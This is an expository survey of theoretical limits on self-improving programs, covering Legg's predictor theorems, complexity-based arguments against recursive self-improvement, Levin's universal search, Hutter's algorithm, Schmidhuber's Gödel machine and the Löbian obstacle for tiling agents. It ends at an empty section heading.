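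No predictor learns every sequence of this kind. Given a predictor p, we can generate a sequence by running p at each step and writing the opposite of its prediction, so that p is wrong every time. The same method works if p outputs probabilities, because we can write whichever symbol p assigns the lower probability. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes that no computable algorithm can learn all computable data.

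A weaker goal is to learn every simple sequence, meaning those of complexity up to some n. The program that defeats a predictor p consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence it generates is at most a constant more complex than p. A predictor with a complexity of 5,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence that is not much more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

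Legg also proves that such predictors exist and need only be slightly more complex than n. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first k symbols match those it has seen, and guesses that program's next symbol. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that generate infinite sequences can produce k + 1 symbols, and any two of them that generate different sequences have already diverged, so every guess from then on is right.

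The predictor needs about n bits to store h, and little else. Like the count of cancelled programs in the proof of Blum's theorem, h is a definite number that no algorithm can compute for every n. If we guessed too high, the predictor would eventually wait forever for programs that had already stopped.

A sequence with high complexity can still be easy to learn. The predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if a billion random symbols come first.

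### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg uses an argument like Chaitin's to show that formal proof cannot identify very powerful predictors. For a given n, we can write a program that lists the theorems of a formal system until it finds one stating that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then outputs p. Only the number n changes from one such program to another, so the program's length is a constant plus a small multiple of log₂ n.

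If the program found such a theorem, and the theorem was true, the complexity of p would also be at most a constant plus a small multiple of log₂ n. But a predictor with this power needs a complexity of about n, which is above that limit when n is large. The system therefore cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power, although infinitely many do. Legg states the theorem for consistent formal systems, but the proof needs the slightly stronger assumption that the system's theorems about predictors are true.

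Legg suggests, without giving the calculation, that the limit on n is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. A thousand bits is 125 characters, so some of these sequences would have programs no longer than a sentence or two. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The result extends to AI systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, since they must predict which actions will bring a reward. A self-improving system could have a predictor this powerful and never be able to prove it.

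This matters less if simple predictors fail only on sequences that we are unlikely to meet. Legg shows that the sequences they fail on take extremely long to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence generated by a program that produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, discards those whose output does not match, and uses the first that remains to predict the next symbol. Eventually it settles on a program that generates the sequence.

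The proof still works if we replace 2ⁿ with 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or with any other computable function. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore exceed every such limit again and again, and Legg calls these sequences "practically impossible to compute".

So there is a short predictor that provably learns every sequence that a real machine could generate. But after only 100 symbols it may have to perform more than 10⁶⁰ steps, so it is useless in practice. Legg's theorems leave open how much faster a practical predictor could become, or how much less data it could need. Legg suggests that researchers would have to limit both the programs that generate the sequences and the predictors to study this, which makes the analysis much harder.

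### The argument that complexity forbids self-improvement

Some people have argued from Kolmogorov complexity that no program can improve itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Matt Mahoney listed several arguments against recursive self-improvement, including that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. Yampolskiy later included the same claim in a survey of possible limits.

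The claim is false as stated. Peter de Blanc replied on the list with a counterexample, a machine that outputs a copy of itself with a model number one higher. Each copy does the same, forever. All these machines are different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some descendant must be more complex. The parent of the first such descendant is no more complex than the original, so it has output a machine more complex than itself.

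McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, agreed with de Blanc and gave the correct rule. The complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. If a program has no input, we can reproduce its successor just by running it, so the successor cannot be much more complex than the program.

The constant can add up over many generations, but only slowly, because the original machine and the number n are enough to reproduce the nth descendant. The number one million takes about 30 bits in an encoding that also marks where the number ends, so after a million generations the complexity has risen by at most about 30 bits plus a constant.

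Mahoney proved such a bound in a model where each program outputs a successor that does better at a fixed goal. According to Yampolskiy, the proof shows that complexity grows by no more than about log n over n generations. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

This is true of knowledge that the system could not have worked out from its own program. If someone tosses a coin out of sight, the system cannot find out how it landed by improving itself. But Mahoney's model excludes learning from outside by definition. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes in *Re: A model of RSI*, Mahoney writes that self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start", and gives machine learning and human education as examples of what does not count as self-improvement.

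Legg's result about complex predictors turns this bound on complexity into a bound on ability. Even after a million generations, a closed system of complexity k cannot output a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n, if n is much greater than k. This is the strongest form of the argument that I can defend from the theorems, but the bound has no practical effect.

The short predictor that learns every sequence a real machine could generate has a low, fixed complexity, so even a simple closed system could output it.

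### Why more complex does not mean more capable

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a version of the argument by a Twitter user called Anton, who defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. Anton argues that a more intelligent program can express more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity (K) than a less intelligent one. To improve itself, a program would have to output a successor with a higher K than its own, which Anton believes is impossible.

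*Contra Anton* replies that better predictors need not have a higher Kolmogorov complexity (K). A short program can specify an ideal method of reasoning, or at least a computable approximation to one. A flawed reasoner may need a much longer program, because its mistakes have to be reproduced too. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate. The commenter adds that several megabytes of false data would also raise a program's complexity.

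Another commenter defends Anton by supposing that the original program is the shortest one that reaches its level of accuracy. Any more accurate program must then be at least as long, because it reaches that level too. But a program that people have written is very unlikely to be the shortest possible. Chaitin's argument also applies, so no reasonable formal system could prove that a long program was the shortest with its level of accuracy. Anton's argument would therefore need a premise that nobody could establish for a real AI.

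K also does not account for running time. One reply to Anton gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A version that plays one practice game and a version that plays 10²⁰ have almost the same K, because their source code differs only in the number of games. But anyone who wants a strong opponent today would much prefer the version that has already finished its 10²⁰ games. McCabe similarly argues that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one but can do far more.

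The same objection applies to another argument on Mahoney's list, that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy gives it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of a method for solving the problem, so the original program could solve it after all. The proof is correct if "can solve" means "would solve given unlimited time". It does not rule out a rewrite that solves in a minute what would have taken the original a century, which is the kind of improvement most people have in mind.

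Finally, real systems take in data, which McCabe notes is hugely complex. Under McCabe's rule, the input's complexity adds to the limit on the output's complexity. A system that reads a gigabyte of new text could gain up to eight billion bits of complexity, compared with about 30 from a million generations in isolation. A hardware source of random numbers would also raise a system's complexity without limit, but would not by itself make the system better at its work.

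### Complexity and mathematical ability

An older, mathematical version of the argument starts from the fact that a program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size must itself be at least about that size. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, argues that it does not follow that a system can solve harder problems only by becoming more complex, and therefore needs information from outside. High complexity is necessary for solving more cases but not sufficient, since "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also make a system more complex.

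Yudkowsky illustrates this with a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which intelligent life evolves and does mathematics for trillions of years. The history of that universe has a complexity of at most about 400 bits, because the program produces all of it. One particular human brain has a much higher complexity, but the simulated civilisation would be much better at mathematics.

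Yudkowsky also thinks that observing the outside world would not help such a system much with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could simulate every experience it might have, up to some length, together with its own reactions. If seeing a certain proof would convince it of a theorem, it could learn this from the simulation without being shown the proof. Observation could take it further only if it had been built to trust some source that happened to be right. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system has limits, and expects that it could never work out the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before halting.

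Readers objected, among other things, that Yudkowsky was refuting a position no one held, namely that self-improvement must happen without sensory input. But Mahoney's definition, from the same year, does require this.

Yudkowsky had also written that he "would drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. Readers objected that such a machine exists. It needs only to contain a description of a machine that runs for at least as long as any halting 50-state machine. It can then run any 50-state machine for that many steps, and if the machine has not halted by then, it never will. Yudkowsky replied that no reasonable method of thinking or learning could obtain this 500-state machine without making a mistake at some point. Nobody has a reliable way to identify it, as with the faster programs on Blum's tasks.

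The objection most relevant to real systems was that Yudkowsky's argument assumes unlimited computing power. If P does not equal NP, an outside source with more computing power could provide proofs that the system could not have found in the time available, and the system could check them without trusting the source. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about systems with as much computing power as they need. A real system has much less, so it can become better at mathematics by reading a proof someone else found, even if an exhaustive search would eventually have found it.

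## Near-optimal algorithms from universal search

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A program can check a proposed factorisation of a 300-digit number by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. For such tasks, called search problems, there is a single short program that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, whenever an answer exists. Leonid Levin stated this theorem without proof in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. According to Lipton (2011), in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, the paper gave no hint of the method, and one historian thought readers missed the theorem because they were so excited by the rest of the paper. Levin later recalled getting the idea from Kolmogorov complexity. A universal machine can describe any string almost as briefly as any other machine can, and a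 similar construction finds answers almost as quickly as any other program can.

### Running every program at once

Universal search runs all programs in parallel on the given input. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024. The fractions add up to at most one, provided each program's text marks where it ends. Whenever a program halts, universal search checks its output and stops if the output is right.

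Suppose a program p of length l finds a right answer in t steps, including the check. After 2ˡ·t steps of universal search, p has had its t steps, so the search must have stopped by then. This holds for every p, including the best one. Nobody has to know what p is or prove that it works, because the check rejects every wrong answer.

A machine with one processor has to take the programs in turn. Hutter describes two schedules for this, both due to Li and Vitányi. The first, SIMPLE, runs the numbered programs one step at a time in the order 1213121412131215… Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on.

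| Program | Steps of the schedule it gets | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, … | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4, 12, 20, 28, 36, … | 1/8 |
| 4 | 8, 24, 40, 56, 72, … | 1/16 |

If program 3 needs five steps to factor 91 and have the result checked, it gets its fifth step at step 36 of the schedule, within the limit of 8 × 5 = 40. If program 1 prints "2 × 3" before then, the check rejects that answer, and only the time program 1 used is lost.

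SIMPLE is extremely wasteful for longer programs. In a list ordered by length, a 100-bit program comes at about position 2¹⁰⁰, so it gets one step in every 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The SEARCH schedule restores the share of 2⁻ˡ for a program of l bits. In phase i, it runs each program shorter than i bits from the beginning for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. The repeated restarts increase the running time by at most about a factor of four.

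Hutter points out that SIMPLE is still only a constant factor slower than SEARCH, because SEARCH is one of the programs on the list. The same is true of any cleverer search method that a self-improving system might invent, because universal search already runs that method for a tiny share of the time.

### The size of the constant

For a 100-bit program, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. Suppose such a program needs a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. SEARCH first gives it that many steps in phase 120. By then, all the phases together may have taken 2¹²¹ steps, which would take the same computer about 10²⁰ years. For a one-kilobyte program, the factor has more than 2,400 digits.

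A better schedule cannot remove the problem unless P equals NP. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, considers satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Suppose that some version of universal search had a slowdown that grew only polynomially with the length of the rival program. For any formula that has a solution, there is a rival program about as long as the formula that contains the solution in its text and outputs it almost at once. The improved search would therefore solve every such formula in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

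The constant is large because universal search has to compete with every program, including those that already contain the answer. A system that favours some programs over others can do better on the particular tasks it encounters. For instance, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes experiments in which reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, shortening the program it needed by ten bits would have given about the same speedup.

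### An optimal algorithm of unknown speed

Universal search for factoring is easy to write. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, concludes that it is already the best factoring algorithm, up to a constant factor, but that we don't know how fast it is. It runs in polynomial time if any factoring algorithm does, and takes longer otherwise.

*On Optimal Inverters*, by Chen and Flum, gives a proof, due to Gurevich, that P equals NP exactly when universal search solves all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. So if P equals NP, a program known for half a century already solves these formulas in polynomial time. Nobody knew whether it does as of early December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

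Universal search never halts on a formula with no solution. If P equals NP, there is some polynomial limit after which it could safely stop and answer "no solution", but a programmer would have to know the limit to write it into the program. As in the proof of Blum's theorem, we can't write the program we want because we don't know a few numbers it needs.

A recent discovery illustrates how little one learns from knowing that universal search is optimal. The exponential time hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. Chen and Flum wrote that they believed it. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)), where C is a constant. Anthropic's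 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by a Claude model.

Both algorithms count a formula's solutions. A program can use these counts to find a solution by fixing one variable at a time, keeping only choices that leave at least one solution. Universal search, which Levin announced in 1973, is at most a constant factor slower than this program, so it already beat the supposed limit on every formula with a solution. Nobody knew this, and running it would not have revealed it because the constant is far too large for any experiment.

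Even the new algorithm's advantage over 2ⁿ is tiny at realistic sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and falls to 0.5n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷). Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that in practice the algorithm will never beat the standard method in existing solvers.

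### Fast checks in unexpected places

Universal search can be no faster than the method it uses to check answers. Hutter therefore considered it unsuitable for matrix multiplication, since the obvious way to check a product is to multiply the matrices again. Sheffield avoids this problem with a randomised check known as Freivalds' trick. To test whether C is the product of A and B, it picks a random column v of zeros and ones and compares C times v with A times (B times v). Multiplying an n × n matrix by a column takes only about n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results differ with a probability of at least one half, so the probability that a wrong product passes twenty independent tests is below one in a million. Universal search has to run more tests on later programs to keep the total chance of error small.

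With this check, universal search multiplies matrices within a constant factor of the fastest method's time, apart from a small chance of error. This partly answers the question left open by Coppersmith and Winograd, who proved that no algorithm that applies one fixed rule is the best, but universal search can switch rules as the matrices grow. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a hypothetical endless sequence of algorithms with running times of n to the power 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on. None of them would be the best, because a faster one always follows. Universal search would be at most a constant factor slower than each, so it would overtake any given one on large enough matrices.

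The theorem provides no information about the exponent's value. People and AI systems found that by other means. OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and then, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), proved that 2.25 is optimal for programs built from arithmetic operations.

### Hutter's algorithm

Many tasks have no fast check of any kind. Hutter's algorithm of 2002 replaces the check on each answer with a proof, found once, that a program always gives the right answer. It starts from a program p* that does the task, however slowly, or from a formal specification of the task. Given an input x, the algorithm, which Hutter calls M, runs three processes in parallel:

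1. The proof search gets 10% of the time. It goes through all the proofs of a formal system in order of length. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the same output as p* and takes at most t_p(y) steps on every input y, the search adds p and its time bound t_p to a list.
2. The time-bound search gets another 10%. It works out the value of every listed time bound for the actual input x, in parallel, with a share of 2^(−l(p) − l(t_p)) for each pair, where l stands for length in bits. It keeps a record of the program with the lowest value so far.
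3. The execution process gets the remaining 80%. It runs the recorded program on x for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is now on record for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. When a program halts, M prints its output and stops.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that

time of M on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p,

where time_tp(x) is the time needed to work out the number t_p(x), and

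d_p = 40·2^(l(p) + l(t_p)),

c_p = 40·2^(l(proof) + 1)·O(l(proof)²).

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. If p needs t steps, the first trial long enough to finish it has at most about 2t steps, and all the earlier trials together take at most about 2t more. That makes 4t steps, and since the execution process gets only 80% of the time, the total is 5t. Giving it a larger share would bring the factor close to 4 but make constants elsewhere larger.

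The formula for c_p comes from the proof search. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) texts of up to l bits, and checking whether one of them is a valid proof takes about l² steps. The search gets a tenth of the time, which contributes a factor of 10. Another factor of 4 allows for the possibility that the execution process is in the middle of a long trial of a slower program when the search finds the better one.

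Unlike universal search, M multiplies the running time by only 5 and adds the huge number c_p rather than multiplying by it. Hutter (2000) notes in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* that M need not spend this extra time twice. The proof search does not depend on x, so M can save its progress and continue from there on the next input.

But M has to run for these c_p steps once. For a proof of 1,000 bits, with the hidden factor in the O term set to 1, c_p is 40 × 2¹⁰⁰¹ × 1,000², or about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 10²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A thousand bits is also very short for a proof that a useful program is correct. Trevisan's argument applies here as well. If c_p grew only polynomially with the length of the program and its proof, P would equal NP.

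The constant d_p matters too, because it affects M's running time on every input. If p and its time bound have a combined length of 1,000 bits, d_p is more than 10³⁰². It multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound, which is usually short because a formula such as 2n³ is easy to evaluate. For some programs, however, the only way to find the running time is to run the program. Computing the bound then takes as long as the task itself, and M is slower than p by a factor of d_p + 5, which is as bad as universal search.

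A programmer in 1990 could have written M for the Fermat task from the beginning of the report, with the 2ⁿ-step program as p*. Because a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exists, M takes no more than a fixed number of steps on any input, however long. But the proof search has to check about 2ˡ texts before it reaches a proof of l bits, so M improves on 2ⁿ steps only when n is larger than l. A complete formal proof of the theorem probably takes many millions of bits. On any shorter input, M would have been no better than the programs with shorter proofs, such as the obvious one.

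Hutter also shows that a program can satisfy the time bound above while being within a constant of the length of the shortest provably correct program. M has a fixed length apart from the text of p*, so replacing that text with the shortest program provably equivalent to p* gives such a program. In Blum's construction, by contrast, each faster program needs a longer table. A system that accepts only proved programs therefore never needs a long program to reach the best growth rate, although a longer program may avoid the constants in the time bound.

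### What the restriction to proofs costs

Blum's theorem also applies to M, so on the tower task some other program is exponentially faster. But M is near-optimal only relative to programs whose correctness and running time the formal system can prove, and Sheffield explains that the system cannot prove that the faster program's table of cancelled programs is correct.

So M is the best program only relative to a set of axioms, and better axioms can make it faster. Chen and Flum give a precise example, using a task of Larry Stockmeyer's for which an algorithm can turn any correct program into one that is far faster on infinitely many inputs. Let T be a formal system that proves only truths, and let M_T be a program like Hutter's that relies on proofs in T. The algorithm can speed up M_T too, but T cannot prove that the faster version is correct. If it could, M_T would already be about as fast.

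A person who trusts T can see that the faster version is correct, and the only extra axiom needed is that T is consistent. Chen and Flum prove that a system extending T can establish the correctness of M_T exactly when it can prove T consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency.

The formal system that Hutter's algorithm M uses cannot prove that M is correct, as van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If the system were inconsistent, it would prove wrong programs correct and M would run them, so a proof that M is correct would also prove that the system is consistent. A self-improving system that adopted only programs it had proved correct from the same axioms could therefore never adopt M. The Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, has similar limits.

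M's proof requirement also excludes every program that gives even one wrong answer, although on Blum's tasks an algorithm can find fast programs that make only finitely many errors. M also needs an exact specification of the task. Hutter concedes that the theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems, which include most of what people want from an AI system, such as good advice or a readable summary.

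### Yes-or-no tasks

Yes-or-no tasks in which a "yes" has a short proof fall between search problems and tasks with no check at all. Satisfiability is one, if the question is only whether a solution exists. Universal search answers "yes" by finding a solution, but sometimes there is a quicker way. For example, a formula might state that a certain 1,000-digit number has a factor other than 1 and itself. A program can recognise formulas of this form and apply a fast test for primes, which shows that the number has such a factor without finding it, whereas universal search would have to find the factor.

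Chen and Flum prove that universal search is not the best way to answer "yes" if NP ∩ coNP is larger than P, as is widely believed. This condition means that for some hard tasks, both the "yes" and the "no" answers have short proofs. But on the hardest formula of each length, universal search is at most polynomially slower than any yes-or-no program, because fixing one variable at a time turns any such program into one that finds solutions.

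It is unknown whether there is a best program for recognizing tautologies, the formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, even if polynomial slowdowns are ignored. Krajíček and Pudlák showed in 1989 that the answer depends on whether there is a best way of writing proofs. A proof system here is a fast program that reads a text and outputs the formula the text proves. It must output only tautologies, and each tautology must be its output for some text. A proof system is best, or p-optimal, if for every other system there is a fast program that translates that system's proofs into it.

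One direction of the result uses universal search to look for proofs in a p-optimal proof system P. Let B be any program that correctly recognises tautologies. A complete record of B accepting a formula is a kind of proof that the formula is a tautology, so B defines a proof system. Since P is p-optimal, some fast program translates B's records into proofs in P. Running B and then translating the record therefore finds proofs in P, and universal search is at most polynomially slower than this. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) applies the same method to any fixed proof system and shows that universal search finds proofs in that system about as quickly as any program can. It remains unknown whether some other system has much shorter proofs.

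One might try to build an optimal proof system by combining all proof systems, as universal search combines all programs. The obstacle, according to *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (2009), is that nobody knows an efficient way to list the proof systems that never prove a falsehood. Universal search can check each answer and reject the wrong ones, but a proof system that is wrong about one formula in a trillion is hard to detect. According to Egidy (2026), in *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems*, an optimal proof system exists if it is given one extra bit for each input length, which indicates whether a particular program's outputs for all texts of a certain length are true.

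Some harder yes-or-no tasks are known to have no best program for recognising "yes" cases. Messner proved that tasks at least as hard as everything solvable in 2^O(n) steps have no p-optimal proof system, and Chen and Flum show that tasks at least as hard as everything solvable in exponential time have no such best program. One example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on moves. For every correct program, there is another that is faster by more than any polynomial on infinitely many winning positions. This is weaker than Blum's speedup, which covers nearly all inputs, but chess is a far more natural task than Blum's.

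Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether tautologies have an optimal proof system. Egidy (2026) reports in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* that researchers still don't know of any task outside NP that has one, and that they conjecture tautologies don't. Many proofs in complexity theory would still work if every program could consult the same outside table of answers. No proof of this kind can settle the question, because Egidy constructs a table with which tautologies have a p-optimal proof system, and Egidy and Glaßer had earlier constructed one with which they have none.

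Egidy also asks whether a program could compute the improvements, as a self-improving system would need to. For the tasks that Messner showed to have no optimal proof system, an algorithm can take any proof system and output a stronger one. This differs from Blum's tasks, where faster programs exist but no algorithm can always produce them. For tautologies, Egidy constructs a table of answers with which there is no optimal proof system and no algorithm that always finds a stronger one. The usual methods of proof therefore cannot rule out that every proof system for tautologies can be improved but no program can always find out how.

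### What a self-improving system gains

Universal search rules out an endless series of improvements like Blum's for search problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. No program can be faster than universal search by more than a constant factor, so a self-improving system could know from the start that it had an optimal algorithm, in theorists' usual sense of the term.

A self-improving AI could get this guarantee with very little extra computing time. Suppose a company gives 99% of its computing time to its present factoring program and 1% to universal search, and takes the first correct answer from either. The combination is provably optimal up to a constant factor, but on every input anyone will ever try, it would almost certainly behave like the old program running about 1% slower. The company would have a valid proof that its algorithm was optimal in this sense, even though it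 had not improved the algorithm and a rival's program might be a million times faster.

The theorem limits how much faster a self-improving system can be than universal search. If the system receives nothing from outside, it and all its later versions count as one program, l bits long. Universal search gives that program a 2⁻ˡ share of its running time, so the system can be at most 2ˡ times faster on any problem with checkable answers. For a one-megabyte system, 2ˡ has about 2.4 million digits.

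## Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

Hutter's algorithm looks for proofs that other programs are fast, but it never changes how it searches, so the huge constants in its running time are permanent. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

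### How a Gödel machine works

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning program, deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. A utility function defines the machine's goal, typically its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The function also accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, which could otherwise be used to earn rewards.

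The proof searcher starts from axioms about the machine. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the memory, for example that a counter goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Other axioms give the utility function, the reward or penalty for each event, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designer assumes about the environment. The axioms also describe the initial software, including the axioms themselves. This is possible because a program can reconstruct its own text from a shorter description, as programs that print themselves do.

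A rewrite happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs programs called proof techniques, which build a proof line by line. Their instructions can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the present contents of part of the memory as a fact. No instruction can add an invalid line.
2. A proof technique writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite.
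3. An instruction called check() tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, meaning a statement that switching to switchprog at a certain time t₁ has a higher utility than carrying on with the present software.
4. If t₁ is still far enough ahead, the machine sets a variable called switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

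In symbols, the target theorem is

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0),

where u is the utility function. The machine can even replace u, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present u.

The search through proof techniques is a version of universal search, so it also has an enormous constant. If the programming language has 64 instructions, a technique 50 instructions long gets about one part in 10⁹⁰ of the search time. The machine can later speed up its own searcher, which universal search cannot do, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first rewrite. A designer could help by adding useful theorems as axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

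### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that can be written formally, and assumes that the axioms are consistent. Under this theorem, whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, starting switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different switchprog later.

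If the machine does not switch to a rewrite, its present software keeps searching and may find and carry out other rewrites. The utility of not switching therefore already includes everything the machine would gain from those later rewrites. If the machine proves that switching now is better, it has also proved that switching now is better than waiting for any of them.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but the theorem compares it only with what this particular machine would do otherwise. Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 days and earns 100 units of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If it kept searching instead, on day d it would find a rewrite that earns 200 a day. Switching now earns 110,000 units in total, and waiting earns 100d + 200(1,000 − d). Switching is better if d is more than 900, so the rewrite worth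 110 a day is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense if the searcher is slow enough. A worse initial searcher makes it easier for a rewrite to be optimal. Another program might earn 1,000 a day, but it doesn't affect the theorem's comparison if the searcher would never find it.

The theorem also requires the target theorem to be true, which consistent axioms don't guarantee. If the axioms describe the processor wrongly, they can still prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

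### Schmidhuber's account of the limits

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. For some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem. Schmidhuber compares this with Blum's speedup theorem and, in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), also with Rice's theorem. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory.

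Blum's tower task illustrates the first limit, because it has a correct program that is exponentially faster than any program that the machine's axioms can prove correct. But a Gödel machine is more flexible than Hutter's algorithm, because it has to prove only that a rewrite raises its utility. It is easy to prove that the fast program with an empty table gives at most k wrong answers. If the utility function puts a small enough penalty on each error, the machine might be able to justify switching to that program.

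Schmidhuber answers the objection that undecidability makes the design unworkable by arguing that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. This is a good reply, and later results on capped evaluation support it. Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That is less convincing, because people often adopt programs they have tested but not proved correct. In the Fermat task, a programmer who believed the theorem in 1990 could have switched to "always answer no" years before anyone proved it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test of each rewrite. The test limits the risk of accepting a bad rewrite but does not guarantee that the machine will find good ones.

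Improvement is also proved only with respect to the utility function. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such a proof does not show that the machine can now decide a task it could not decide before.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's readers asked what prevents a later rewrite from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all its effects on later rewrites. But the machine cannot know what those later rewrites will be, so the proof has to rely on some general reason to trust them.

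*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of a very similar agent, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design fails, and named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

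Suppose a machine M₁ takes an action only if its formal system A proves that the action is safe. M₁ is considering whether to build a faster machine, M₂, that follows the same rule and uses the same system. M₁ must first prove that everything M₂ will do is safe. It can prove that M₂ will take an action only if A proves the action safe. To finish the argument, M₁ must infer "this action is safe" from "A proves that this action is safe".

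Löb's theorem blocks this step, because it states that if A can prove "if A proves φ, then φ is true", A can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system cannot prove itself reliable about a statement "except when it already knows the answer". So if A could prove this step for all actions at once, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

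Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose A proves that if A proves φ, then φ is true. Adding "φ is false" to A as an axiom gives a larger system, which can prove that A does not prove φ. The larger system is inconsistent exactly when A proves φ, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, which means that A proves φ.

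M₁ can thus approve M₂ only if it can already prove that each action M₂ might take is safe. This defeats the purpose of building M₂, which was to find good actions that M₁ had not thought of.

The obstacle affects even simple rewrites of a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the rewrite takes. But a faster searcher will find target theorems sooner, which is an advantage only if the rewrites those theorems justify are good. The machine's axioms cannot prove in general that the target theorems derived from them are true.

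### Attempts to get round the obstacle

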